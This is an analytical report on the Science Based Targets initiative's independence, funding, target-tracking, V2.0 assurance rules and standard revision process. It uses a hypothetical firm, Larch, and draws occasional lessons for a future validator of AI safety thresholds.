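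SBTi Services says that the assessment is not a pre-validation, does not influence the outcome and does not guarantee approval. It also says the assessment is not meant as advice, although the analyst uses the second call to "explore target-setting options" with the company. The difference between explaining options and recommending one is small, but it matters in other certification schemes. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, certifiers may not offer consultancy on such systems, because a certifier that has helped to design something will be reluctant to fail it.

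There are good arguments for the service. V2.0 is complicated, the information is about published criteria, and companies that understand the rules make fewer mistakes. SBTi Services also knows the rules better than any consultant Larch could hire, and it charges a fixed public price. GRI, which writes standards for sustainability reports, sells something similar. Under GRI's *Pricing Policy*, a company pays €4,400 for the basic service on its content index, the list that shows where a report covers each required item. But GRI does not then approve or reject the report as a whole, so selling this help creates less of a conflict of interest.

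SBTi Services may be reluctant to reject a target it has already assessed for a fee. Suppose an analyst tells Larch in writing that its scope 3 target needs no change, and a reviewer finds a year later that it does. Rejecting the target would mean admitting that a paid report was wrong. Neither the announcement nor the booking page bars the analyst who wrote the assessment from reviewing the submission. SBTi Services also has a financial conflict of interest, because it can sell more assessments when a standard is harder to understand. If a quarter of the 4,299 corporates with validated targets at the end of 2025 paid full price, the service would bring in $4.5 million, about as much as the subsidiary's profit in 2024.

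The paid assessment service looks acceptable with two additions. SBTi Services should not let analysts review submissions from companies they have assessed, and it should publish approval rates for companies that bought an assessment and for those that didn't. A higher rate among buyers could reflect better preparation rather than favoritism, but a large gap would justify a closer look. A validator for AI thresholds might struggle with the first rule because few people can judge a frontier model's capabilities, and the same people might have to both assess companies and review their submissions.

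### The carbon credit statement of April 2024

The most serious dispute about the SBTi's independence concerned its rules, not any single company's target. In January 2024 the SBTi announced that it would revise its Corporate Net-Zero Standard and add guidance on scope 3. One open question was whether companies could count environmental attribute certificates toward their targets. These are tradable certificates for an environmental benefit, such as a unit of renewable electricity. The SBTi also uses the term for carbon credits, which each represent one tonne of emissions avoided or removed elsewhere. Larch has promised to reduce its scope 3 emissions from 9,000 tonnes to 5,220. If credits counted in full, it could stop at 7,000 tonnes and buy 1,780 credits.

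On 9 April 2024 the SBTi's Board of Trustees announced that it would extend the use of carbon offsets to scope 3 emissions "beyond the current limits" (SBTi, 2024, as quoted by the trade magazine Just Drinks). The announcement surprised most of the staff, according to Trellis' *Read leaked protest letter SBTi staff angry over new carbon offset policy*.

The staff replied the next day in a letter to the Board and the chief executive, Luiz Amaral. Jessop's *Climate target group in turmoil over carbon offsetting plan* (2024), published by Reuters, reports that they called for Amaral's removal and the reversal of the plan, and accused the leadership of acting without a sound scientific basis. The signatories came from the validation, technical and communications teams, among others, and included several heads of department. AFP's *Corporate climate pledge weakened by carbon offsets move* (2024)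 quotes them as wanting to keep the SBTi from becoming "a greenwashing platform where decisions are unduly influenced by lobbyists". They also threatened unspecified further action.

The outside advisers were also angry. According to edie's *Experts threaten to quit SBTi's advisory groups*, members of two advisory groups wrote that the Board had acted "without prior discussion" and asked it to retract the statement. At the groups' last meeting, in February, SBTi staff had proposed an approach to scope 3 that did not include credits or any other certificates. NewClimate Institute objected in *The SBTi Board's statement on carbon credits is not grounded in science* that the Board had bypassed an evidence review that SBTi staff were still carrying out. The ICVCM, a body that sets quality rules for carbon credits, welcomed the decision.

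Within days the Board clarified that the existing standards had not changed. On 19 April the SBTi (2024) called the original statement a "strategic steer" to explore the possible role of certificates, and the Board regretted that it had been "open to misinterpretation". Amaral apologized for the distress the episode had caused. On 2 July he announced that he would step down for personal reasons, and he left at the end of the month. On 5 July Bloomberg (2024) reported on a letter from the Technical Council, the body that must approve a standard before the Board adopts it. The council asked for steps to rebuild trust between staff and leadership and for the publication of procedures for monitoring the risks of external influence, but it did not ask for anyone's removal.

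Press reports alleged that the Bezos Earth Fund had pressed board members to relax the SBTi's position on carbon credits, and in September 2024 the Financial Times reported alarm about the influence of the fund and Amazon on the carbon credit market. The fund's support for the SBTi had ended by early 2025. The SBTi explained that a three-year grant had expired as planned (Holder, *Reports*, BusinessGreen).

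On 9 April 2024, the Board published a statement containing the words "has decided", before the technical bodies had considered the proposal. It had formally adopted a procedure for developing standards only four months earlier, in December 2023. The Board maintained that it had respected this procedure and had only set a strategic direction, which is its job. The words "has decided" make that hard to accept, although no rule in force changed.

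The Board's reasons for acting are less clear. Staff raised suspicions about lobbyists and "potential" conflicts of interest, but these were not findings. The Bezos Earth Fund was a core funder when the Board published its statement. That gave the fund access, but no published document appears to show that it asked for the statement. The Board also had an ordinary reason to consider credits, because companies had complained for years that they could not meet scope 3 targets. Staff had demanded Amaral's removal less than three months before he resigned, but nothing published establishes a connection.

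The motive behind the statement may matter less to someone designing a validator than it did to journalists. The statement would have been a mistake even if no donor had mentioned credits, because it announced the answer to a question that the SBTi's own experts were still studying. Donor influence is hard to prove or disprove, but it is easy to check whether the Board has followed a rule against announcing technical conclusions before the Technical Council votes.

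### Repairs since 2024

The SBTi's main response was procedural. In accounts signed in March 2025, its trustees recorded that they had received training on the procedure for developing standards and "shall follow" it. The revised Net-Zero Standard then went through consultation and a pilot. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *SBTi Net-Zero Standard V2.0*, credits count only in the new version's optional program for ongoing emissions, in addition to a company's required targets.

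In January 2026 the SBTi became a Community Member of ISEAL, an international association of sustainability standards that publishes codes of good practice. This entry-level membership shows that the SBTi has accepted ISEAL's principles, but not yet that an outsider has checked its conduct against them. ISEAL calls a member "Code Compliant" only after an independent evaluation against its code.

In *Governing Climate Credibility*, an outside review from the University of Oxford published in September 2026, McGivern, Becker and colleagues examined the governance of the SBTi and four other standard-setting organizations. They found that fundraising was structurally separate from technical work. But formal ways to evaluate boards were largely absent across the five, and at several it was difficult to trace how evidence and comments from consultations had led to a final decision. They add that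 governance takes staff time, and that donors do not always see it as worth funding.

The IKEA Foundation, the SBTi's largest donor, paid for the independent review, which assesses the SBTi and studies who influences standard-setters. The researchers also thank the foundation for guidance throughout the project. The criticisms are reasonable and the researchers name the sponsor on an early page, so there is no particular reason to distrust the findings. Still, the review depended on a donor with a stake in one of the organizations it studied.

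### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay a checker comes from factories in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a change to environmental audits in the state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute already had to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly.

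Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system for two years, while the rest kept the old one. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

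Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest people. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

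The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment does not show how much the central pool, random assignment and repeat measurements each contributed to the improvement. It also concerned smoke measurements, which have a true answer that an engineer can check the next day, unlike judgments about whether a target is ambitious enough.

Larch pays SBTi Services, but unlike the Gujarat plants, it cannot choose a more lenient reviewer within the SBTi or bargain over the price. The Gujarat problem is more likely to appear in the independent assurance that V2.0 requires for base-year data, because Larch chooses the assurance firm, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the firm again, as the plants did. Auditors of company data must follow professional rules and have reputations to protect, so the distortion is probably smaller than in Gujarat, but the incentive is the same.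 A validator could repeat a sample of assurance checks at its own expense, and if it found many errors, it could assign assurance firms to companies itself.

### Fees, grants, levies and pooled payment

Fees are practical because they grow with the work. The SBTi probably could not have reviewed thousands of targets on grants alone. Fees can also encourage better submissions. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, charges fees to recover the cost of validating cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, and charges extra when a report takes longer to review because it is complex or of poor quality. SBTi Services bases its fees on revenue, so applicants of equal size pay the same however careful their submissions are.

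But an AI validator would not have the small fees that keep SBTi Services from depending on any one company. If five companies split the cost of a $10 million validator equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. If one left, the validator would have to dismiss staff, and everyone involved would know that when discussing a borderline case.

Grants free the validator from the companies under review but make it depend on a few donors. The SBTi gained access to $18 million of additional funding when it incorporated as a charity, according to BusinessGreen's *Science Targets Initiative awarded charitable status, eyes expansion*, so donors may care about legal form as well as results. Donors can also leave when their priorities change, and some have views on the rules or got their money from a company subject to them. Such conflicts would be difficult to avoid in AI, because much of the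 private money available for AI safety comes from people who have invested in AI companies or worked for them.

A levy is a compulsory charge on everyone in a sector, including companies that dislike the validator's last decision. The IFRS Foundation (2026), whose boards write accounting and sustainability disclosure standards, is moving in this direction. It wants all users of its standards to contribute to their cost through their jurisdictions, though it still needed a cost-cutting program in 2025. A levy protects the validator best, but it requires a law or at least a contract that companies cannot easily leave, and a new voluntary body has neither.

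Pooled payment is the nearest substitute. Companies pay into a fund, and someone else decides which checker to hire and what to pay. The results from Gujarat support this arrangement where several checkers compete, and they support repeat checks almost anywhere. A pool is less useful with a single validator, but it can still separate the timing of payment from the timing of decisions. If each AI company paid five years of non-refundable contributions in advance, a company that left after an unwelcome verdict in the second year could not get its money back.

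A pool for the checkers would not settle who pays the people who write the rules. At the SBTi, profits from fees help pay them, and those profits grow with the number of companies. The charity could set in advance how much of the profit it may spend on writing standards and put the rest into lower fees or random audits. Its trustees would then have less to gain from a standard that attracts more companies, but they would need other money for the rule-writers, most likely from another foundation.

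## Checking whether validated targets are met

Companies pay SBTi Services to judge their targets. Until V2.0, the SBTi had no standard way to find out whether a company met its target. Larch would publish its emissions every year, but nobody at the SBTi would compare them with the target.

Fortune's *Science based target is business's favorite new climate change catchphrase* (2021) reported that the SBTi had no tools or procedure for following up after it approved a pledge. In *SBTi company effort tracking*, a thread on the SBTi's online forum, a user named Jay asked whether a company that had promised a 25% cut over ten years would have to show 12.5% at its five-year review, and what would happen if it couldn't. The reply cited a progress framework still under development. The SBTi now concedes that earlier versions of its standards mainly assessed how ambitious targets were in advance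 and did not formally require a company to set new targets after finishing the old ones.

### What became of 1,041 targets for 2020

Because the SBTi kept no record of results, the best evidence on delivery comes from research on corporate targets in general. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, used the questionnaires that companies submit to CDP, one of the SBTi's founding partners. They selected targets that ended in 2020, ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

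The researchers counted a target as achieved if the company reported reaching it, and as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short. They counted it as "disappeared" if the company stopped mentioning it before 2021 without having achieved it. They left out companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
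| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Some of the 320 had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, while others seem to have dropped it quietly when they fell behind. For the missing absolute targets, the researchers could work out the result from the emissions the companies still reported, and 63.2% of these companies would have missed. If the same share held for all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported a miss. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* gives the example of Finnair, whose financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when the year arrived, by which time the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

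Counting only admitted failures can be misleading. In the energy sector, only two companies reported a miss, but about 39% of targets disappeared. Targets also disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, or that companies elsewhere may report their successes less accurately. Either way, a general duty to disclose emissions does not seem to be enough without a requirement to report on each target until it ends.

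Companies faced almost no consequences for missing their targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the 88. There was no significant penalty in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, except that the rating firm MSCI gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. Announcing the targets had significantly improved companies' media sentiment and environmental scores.

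The media covered the missed targets of three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted the miss in their own reports. After news headlines reported the failures of Kraft Heinz and FedEx, their shares fell 5.8% and 4.2% respectively, relative to what market movements would predict. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that publicity can hurt companies and that the ones hurt are those that admit missing their targets. A validator could remove this penalty for honesty by publishing every company's result.

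These figures are not a success rate for the SBTi, because Jiang and colleagues did not choose companies for having validated targets and relied on companies' own reports. Validated targets might fail more often, because they have to meet a minimum level of ambition, or less often, because companies that accept outside review may be more serious. Jiang and colleagues found no link between a target's ambition and whether it failed.

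Comparing emissions at companies with and without validated targets would not show whether validation reduces emissions, because companies choose whether to apply and those already planning cuts have the most reason to do so. Even in the CDP data, companies with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than those without. V2.0 may allow a better test. Companies just above the size limits for Category A must set scope 3 targets and obtain assurance, while similar companies just below need not. If emissions fell faster in the first group, the requirements would be a more likely explanation than differences between the companies. However, this comparison would measure the effect of the extra requirements, not of validation itself.

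### Cuts made with certificates

A company can also meet its target without emitting less. It can calculate the emissions from its electricity using either the average emissions of the local grid or the electricity it has contracted for. The second method lets it count power as clean if it holds certificates from a wind or solar farm. Companies can buy these certificates separately from the electricity, in which case they are called unbundled.

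Suppose all 400 tonnes of Larch's scope 2 emissions come from electricity. Larch has promised to cut scopes 1 and 2 from 1,000 tonnes to 580. If it buys certificates for all its electricity, its reported total falls to 600 tonnes, and it needs to cut only 20 more from its vans and paint shop. The factory uses as much power as before. If the wind farm would have run anyway, the certificates account for 95% of the promised cut without reducing actual emissions.

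Bjørn, Lloyd, Brander and Matthews concluded in 2022 that renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets. When they removed the cuts that companies with these targets had claimed through certificates, the companies' combined scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019 no longer fell fast enough to match a 1.5°C pathway.

V2.0 partly closes this route. It separates the targets for scopes 1 and 2, so certificates can no longer make up for a paint shop that still burns gas. If Larch sets its scope 2 target in tonnes, the SBTi measures progress only in the physical inventory, which uses the local grid average and ignores certificates. But Larch may instead promise to raise its share of low-carbon electricity, and certificates count toward that. The SBTi still accepts unbundled certificates if the generator was built or refitted within the last fifteen years.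 Certificates must normally come from the grid region where the electricity is used, but they only have to match consumption over the year, not hour by hour.

The new rules on public claims are stricter. A company may claim a reduction in emissions only if its physical inventory has changed. If Larch meets its electricity target entirely with certificates, it may say only that it has contributed to decarbonizing the electricity system. Larch could therefore truthfully report that it met its scope 2 target in a year when its physical scope 2 emissions rose, and a customer would need to know both rules to understand how. Hans and Mooldijk think the distinction reflects the SBTi's own evidence review of March 2025, which found "limited consensus" on whether certificates can support claims about emissions.

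### The assurance model in V2.0

V2.0 adds a second assessment at the end of each five-year cycle. The company itself reports progress against each target every year, starting with the first reporting cycle after validation, and describes any serious barriers and what it is doing about them. A full scope 3 inventory is only recommended in these annual reports, although scope 3 emissions make up most of Larch's footprint.

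When the cycle ends, the company prepares a progress assessment. It must submit a complete inventory of its scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, calculate the change since the base year, and report separately any certificates or projects that did not change its own emissions. A Category A company must then obtain at least limited assurance of the data and calculations from an independent third party, which is recommended but not required for Category B.

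A validation body recognized by the SBTi then carries out the end-of-cycle assessment, which has to be complete within 12 months of the end of the cycle. The company agrees to let the SBTi show the results on the Target Dashboard within six months after that. A result for 2030 could therefore become public there as late as the middle of 2032. The company can submit its next targets up to 24 months before the old ones end, and must do so no later than 12 months after. (Hans and Mooldijk's comparison table lists V2.0 as requiring no targets after the first, but SBTi's explanation of the standard says that new targets are required.)

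The validation body does not check the figures at this stage either. SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026) states for both assessments that "Neither the SBTi nor any SBTi-recognized validation body independently verifies the emissions data". For a Category A company, the only outsider who looks at the underlying data is again an assurance firm that the company chose and paid. A Category B company may have no such outsider.

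The assessment criteria require a company to calculate and report its progress, explain the barriers and, in Category A, have its progress assured. They don't require it to have met its target, so a company that misses badly has so far satisfied the standard if it reports the miss properly. A company that fails to report can't get new targets approved until it corrects the failure.

### From "performance" to "progress"

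Both consultation drafts called the final check a "performance assessment". The SBTi changed the name to avoid overstating the validation body's role, since the company assesses itself and a third party checks the work. It also replaced "performance" with "progress" throughout the standard. V2.0 recognizes certificates and projects whose effects may not appear in a company's own emissions, so "performance" would describe the result poorly. The SBTi's quality review, outside lawyers and the Technical Council also raised the concern that the word can imply "a definitive judgment on achievement, impacts or compliance".

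The first reason is fair, and the old name would have misled people. Even Hans and Mooldijk, who know the standard well, describe the SBTi as moving into "verifying companies' progress", which is more than it promises to do. The second is harder to accept. Customers, lenders and journalists would want an outside body to give a definitive judgment on achievement at the end of a target, and companies in the 2020 study often avoided making that judgment in public. Instead of lowering expectations with a new name, the SBTi could have strengthened its checks to justify the old one.

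SBTi explored random spot checks in the second draft of its standard, in late 2025, as a way to support the integrity of the system, but its description of the final model doesn't include them. SBTi says it streamlined the process to keep it practical for companies and for itself, but gives no separate reason for leaving out the spot checks. They could still return, because SBTi plans to publish more detailed assurance rules before the standard takes effect.

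Few checks would be needed. If all of the roughly 12,000 companies with validated targets moved to V2.0, about 2,400 would finish a cycle each year, and checking one in fifty against meter readings and fuel bills would mean about 50 checks a year. Repeat checks were part of the system that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, though they were done on a larger scale there.

### The best-efforts clause

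According to SBTi's *Reporting & Assessing Target Progress* (2026), companies pursue their targets "on a best-efforts basis, subject to stated assumptions and dependencies". A company must take all relevant actions within its control or influence. A company that misses its targets may still set new ones if it can demonstrate that it did this and took credible action to overcome barriers.

According to Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard*, the SBTi argues that the clause encourages companies to set ambitious targets instead of cautious ones. A spokesperson denied that it lowers the bar. ESG Today's *SBTi Releases Finalized New Corporate Net Zero Standard* reports that the SBTi also acknowledges that factors outside a company's control may affect progress. For example, Larch can't make its aluminum supplier build a cleaner smelter.

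Jessica Nicol, an analyst at the research group Zero Carbon Analytics, counts the clause among the standard's "pretty big loopholes", OneStop ESG reports. *The Science Based Targets initiatives caves in to corporate lobbying*, a post on the blog REDD-Monitor, likewise objects that a company can miss its target and simply argue that it tried.

The SBTi's argument about incentives is weaker than it looks. A validator with a minimum standard already prevents companies from setting very cautious targets, so leniency can only encourage ambition above the minimum. Few companies have much to gain from exceeding it, because the SBTi gives no higher approval for doing so. Leniency probably matters more to companies deciding whether to join at all, which may be a good reason for the clause, though not the one the SBTi gives.

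The critics tend to overlook two safeguards. Under the criteria, a structural constraint may affect how a company describes its progress, but not how that progress is assessed. Companies must also publish the barriers they face and their plans for dealing with them. SBTi made this disclosure mandatory partly because outside lawyers warned of greenwashing if companies could repeatedly fall short without explaining why.

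The clause lacks a test of effort. Under the standard, a shortage of clean electricity does not count as a structural constraint if it is due to the company's preferences or to cost alone. The standard sets no equally clear limit for a paint shop. If Larch decides that electric ovens are too expensive, a reviewer has little basis for judging whether it used the "available levers".

A best-efforts clause would be much harder to defend for AI safety thresholds than for emissions targets. A company may miss an emissions target because of a power grid it does not control, but an AI company can always hold back a model until its safeguards are finished.

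### When Larch misses its 2030 target

Suppose that under V1.3.1 Larch emits 800 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 in 2030, instead of the promised 580. It has cut 200 of the 420 tonnes it promised, or 48%.

Larch is supposed to publish the 800 tonnes in its own report, but no outsider has to check the figure. Neither the five-year review nor the dashboard would show that Larch had missed its target, and Larch would not get the "commitment removed" label.

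If Larch wants to stay in the system, it has to set its next targets under V2.0. SBTi's *Executive Summary* (2026) closes Version 1 to new targets at the end of 2027 and advises companies with 2030 targets to begin setting their next ones in 2028. Larch's new targets would start from its latest emissions, and the old miss would not count against it. The SBTi has promised minimum progress criteria, but only for companies that have completed a first cycle under V2.0. Larch's first cycle would run from 2030 to 2035, so the criteria could not block it before about 2036.

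Suppose V2.0 had applied from the start. Larch's scope 1 emissions are 600 tonnes in 2025, and a straight line to zero in 2050 requires 480 tonnes in 2030. Larch reaches only 570 tonnes, making a quarter of the promised cut, because the local grid operator was late connecting Larch's new electric ovens.

| | V1.3.1 | V2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who calculates the result | Larch | Larch |
| Outside check of the data | None required | Limited assurance, from a firm Larch hires |
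| Review by the validator | None of the result | End-of-cycle assessment within 12 months |
| Where the miss appears | Larch's own reports | Larch's own reports and the Target Dashboard |
| Explanation of the miss | Not required in a standard form | Barriers and planned actions, published |
| Next target | Starts from 2030 emissions, under V2.0 | Starts from 2030 emissions |

Larch explains the delay and sets a new target starting from 570 tonnes. SBTi points out that higher emissions at the end of one cycle mean steeper cuts in the next. This is true in tonnes, since Larch must now cut 28.5 tonnes a year instead of 24 to reach zero by 2050. But each year's cut is 5% of its 2030 emissions, whether or not it met the first target.

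Even if Larch follows the steeper line exactly from 2030 on, by 2050 it will have emitted about 1,125 tonnes more than it would have on the original line, an excess of 15%. To stay within the original total, it would have to reach zero in about 2046 instead of 2050.

The Budget-Conserving Contraction method in the first draft of V2.0 worked along these lines, adjusting a company's target for its past emissions so that it would keep to its carbon budget. Of those who responded to the consultation, 47% preferred the simpler straight-line method and 31% the budget method, which many considered too complex and too dependent on old data. SBTi's analysis found that requiring a recent base year made the two methods much more similar. This is true for a company setting its first target, but if a company has just missed a target, using a recent base year erases its excess emissions from the calculation.

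The first draft had also proposed that companies make up for missed scope 1 targets by buying permanent carbon removals (carbon dioxide taken out of the air and stored). Few respondents supported this, and most preferred a more ambitious target in the next cycle. The final standard only recommends removals after a miss and does not count them toward the target. This preserves the target's meaning, but Larch does not have to make up for the 1,125 tonnes.

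### The minimum progress criteria

Whether missing a target has any consequence within the SBTi will depend on the minimum progress criteria. The SBTi has said it will set these out in its Assurance Manual, which it does not appear to have published yet. Companies can submit targets under V2.0 from February 2027, so the earliest applicants may have to commit before they know how much progress will be enough.

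The SBTi has already found it difficult to set a number, and dropped the 90% threshold it had proposed for its optional recognition program. A low threshold would be easier to defend. For example, a company might have to deliver at least half of each promised cut before it could set new targets on the ordinary terms. Larch, at 25%, would fail, and the SBTi could ask for a faster path or an independent review of Larch's excuse. The exact figure would be arbitrary, as the 40% trigger for scope 3 was, but companies would know it in advance.

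Whatever threshold it chooses, the SBTi should publish the percentage of each target that each company achieved, in one place and on one date each year. Jiang and colleagues suggest fixed announcement dates for emissions, like those for company earnings, to focus media and investor attention. The SBTi will already have the numbers from the end-of-cycle assessments. The first numbers should arrive in about 2031, sixteen years after it began approving targets.

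## Revising the standard

The SBTi introduced the end-of-cycle assessment and the best-efforts clause in a revision that took just over two years. The revision began in April 2024, the month of the Board's statement on carbon credits, so it also tested whether the SBTi would now follow its own procedure.

### From terms of reference to adoption

SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* and SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) give the dates.

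| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The SBTi publishes terms of reference, which it later revises twice |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | The Technical Council discusses the first draft and approves it for consultation |
| March 2025 | Five expert working groups of about 20 members each begin work |
| 18 March to 1 June 2025 | First public consultation, 117 questions |
| June to August 2025 | Pilot survey, answered by 323 companies |
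| 31 October 2025 | The Technical Council approves the second draft |
| October to December 2025 | Mock validation with about 50 companies |
| 6 November to 12 December 2025 | Second public consultation, 97 questions |
| March 2026 | The chief technical officer approves the final draft, and the working groups comment on it |
| 8 May 2026 | The Technical Council approves the standard |
| 21 May 2026 | The Board of Trustees adopts it |

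The terms of reference set the aims, including a better approach to scope 3 and a way to assess whether companies meet their targets. The expert groups covered electricity, scope 3, carbon removals, ongoing emissions, and data and claims. They only gave advice, and the SBTi publishes the minutes of their meetings.

The Technical Council influenced the text. It asked that companies be allowed to set their organizational boundaries as local regulation requires, and the SBTi added the option. Some of its members also opposed hourly matching, which the SBTi then made optional. The Board adopted the standard 13 days after the council approved it, and the SBTi records no changes by the Board during that time.

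Neither document explains how the SBTi chooses the council's members, or whether the Board may amend a text that the council has approved. Both points matter after April 2024, because the council's approval would protect very little if the Board could rewrite a standard after the vote or replace members who voted against it. A new validator should publish a rule on each. The safest rule on amendments is probably that the board can accept a text or send it back with reasons, but not edit it.

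Parts of V2.0 never went through public consultation. Companies had asked to count certain emission-cutting projects in their value chains toward their targets, but neither draft contained a criterion for this because the SBTi had not worked out the accounting. The Technical Council agreed on an accounting approach in April 2026, reviewed the new criterion once in writing and discussed it online. The SBTi still has to decide how projects outside a company's own inventory will affect its progress assessment. The SBTi's executives proposed the final form of the exception for emissions from sold products after the second consultation had tested several options. A third consultation limited to the new criteria would have added a few weeks to a two-year process.

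Two years may be a reasonable time to revise a standard with 46 criteria. It would be far too long for some AI rules, since OpenAI had to interpret and apply its Critical threshold within a few weeks.

### Who answered the consultations

The SBTi received 857 survey responses in the first consultation and 915 in the second, which lasted less than half as long.

| Share of survey responses | First consultation | Second consultation |
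|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 75% |
| Industry associations | 7% | 9% |
| Civil society | 10% | 8% |
| Academia | 4% | 3% |
| Located in high-income countries | 93% | 86% |
| Category A companies | 53% | 60% |
| Category B companies | 19% | 11% |

The overall percentages from these surveys therefore mostly reflect the views of companies. Civil society groups sent about 86 responses to the first survey and about 73 to the second. If all of them had switched sides on a question, the total would have moved by ten points at most. The SBTi sometimes gives separate figures for each group, which are more useful. Small firms hardly took part, although they hold a large share of the validated targets.

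The SBTi reports a drop in respondents outside the richest regions between its two consultations, including a fall from 185 to 12 in those active in Africa. Most of this apparent drop probably comes from a change in counting. The first set of regional figures adds up to 2,111, far more than the 857 responses, so respondents must have named every region where they operated. The second set adds up to 912, about one region per respondent. Asia's share of responses rose from 8% to 17%.

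### Hourly matching of electricity

Suppose a factory uses 2 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour, day and night, and buys the same yearly amount from a solar farm that produces 6 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day. All the factory's electricity counts as low-carbon if purchases are matched to use over the year, but only a third does if they are matched hour by hour, because the factory runs on the ordinary grid for the other 16 hours. A company that has to match by the hour must also pay for wind, storage or some other supply that is available at night.

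The first draft asked companies to match clean electricity to the time they use power, where possible. The second made hourly matching compulsory for companies using at least 10 gigawatt-hours a year in one grid region, covering 50% of their use from 2030, 75% from 2035 and 90% from 2040. The factory, which uses about 17.5 gigawatt-hours a year, would have failed in 2030. Under the final standard, it passes with annual matching and only has to report the share it matches hourly.

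More than half of all respondents, and every stakeholder group except academics, disagreed on balance with all the proposed timetables. This doesn't show that civil society wanted no rule, since a group can also reject a timetable for being too slow. Companies complained about missing data and tracking systems, and warned that the rule could undermine power purchase agreements, long-term contracts that help developers finance new wind and solar farms. Some members of the Technical Council shared that concern and questioned the assumptions in the studies that support hourly matching.

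The SBTi reasoned that a reporting duty would encourage better tools and let companies learn to measure hourly matching without affecting their targets. It plans a call for evidence on when the method works best. It also created an optional recognition program for companies that reach 50% hourly matching until 2030, 75% until 2035 and 90% after that. The draft would have made the same thresholds mandatory, but five years later.

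The complaint about missing tools was a better reason to delay the requirement than to remove it, since the draft required nothing until 2030. The objection about power purchase agreements is stronger, because a rule that discouraged new wind farms would defeat its purpose. But the SBTi admits that it has not systematically assessed the quality of the sources behind the technical objections. SBTi (2026) also describes hourly matching as "generally preferable" to annual matching, and Hans and Mooldijk consider the science on its benefits clear.

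Hourly matching may still become compulsory through the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes emissions accounting rules. The Protocol has proposed its own hourly criterion and will not decide on it before 2027. V2.0 requires companies to follow the latest version of the Protocol's rules, so the SBTi has partly left the decision to the Protocol.

### The public net-zero pledge

The first draft required a company to promise publicly, before validation, that it would reach net zero by 2050. This pledge would have replaced the old commitment to set targets. Most respondents liked the idea, but some companies feared for their reputations in countries where climate pledges are controversial. The second draft therefore replaced the pledge with an "ambition", and the SBTi asked whether publishing it should be compulsory or recommended.

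In the second consultation, 86% of respondents supported public disclosure, but 30% thought public scrutiny could deter companies from taking part, so at least 16% held both views. Eighteen percent were concerned that companies would publish ambitions before anyone had validated their targets. This concern was about as common in industry (18%) as in civil society (20%) and academia (21%). Outside lawyers added that a public ambition without a plan behind it could expose a company to greenwashing claims.

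The SBTi dropped the pledge and now requires a company's highest governing body to approve the targets and take responsibility for them. It said the pledge created legal risk and a barrier to participation, but acknowledged that it had strong support in the consultation.

The SBTi had good reason to distrust early promises after removing 239 net-zero commitments in March 2024. But the lawyers' objection and the concern about unvalidated ambitions were both about timing, and the SBTi could have addressed both by requiring the pledge when a company publishes its validated targets. Instead, the SBTi kept part of the pledge in the transition plan, where every company must describe actions consistent with net zero by 2050. Category A companies must publish that plan within 15 months of validation. A customer can still find out what Larch intends for 2050, but has to read a plan instead of one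 sentence.

### Carbon credits and removals

The Board's April 2024 statement suggested that companies might use carbon credits to meet scope 3 targets. V2.0 doesn't allow this, but companies can buy credits, or fund other climate action, to earn recognition in a separate program with three levels. If Larch's emissions stayed at 10,000 tonnes a year, the yearly minimum would be as follows.

| Level | Emissions covered | What Larch would pay for |
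|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 1%, or 100 tonnes | Credits for 100 tonnes, or a budget at any price per tonne |
| Advanced | 10%, including all of scopes 1 and 2, or 1,000 tonnes | Credits for 1,000 tonnes, or a budget of $20,000 |
| Leadership | 100%, or 10,000 tonnes | A budget of $800,000 that must include credits for 10,000 tonnes |

None of this money would count toward Larch's targets. The budgets are based on prices of $20 a tonne at the Advanced level and $80 at the Leadership level. The SBTi describes $80 as the lower end of the estimates for a science-based carbon price. For a company like Larch, the Leadership budget is 40 times the Advanced one, so few such companies are likely to choose it.

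The SBTi's first draft proposed separate interim targets for removing carbon, to match the scope 1 emissions a company expects to have left at net zero, and asked whether they should be compulsory. Of those who responded, 60% considered compulsory removals a barrier to entry. The SBTi then merged removals into the recognition program and planned to require them later. Most of the experts in the two relevant working groups wanted the requirement to start in 2030. The SBTi chose 2035 after asking companies about the 2030 date, which 45% said would make them less interested, less ready or unwilling to seek validation and 28% said would make no difference.

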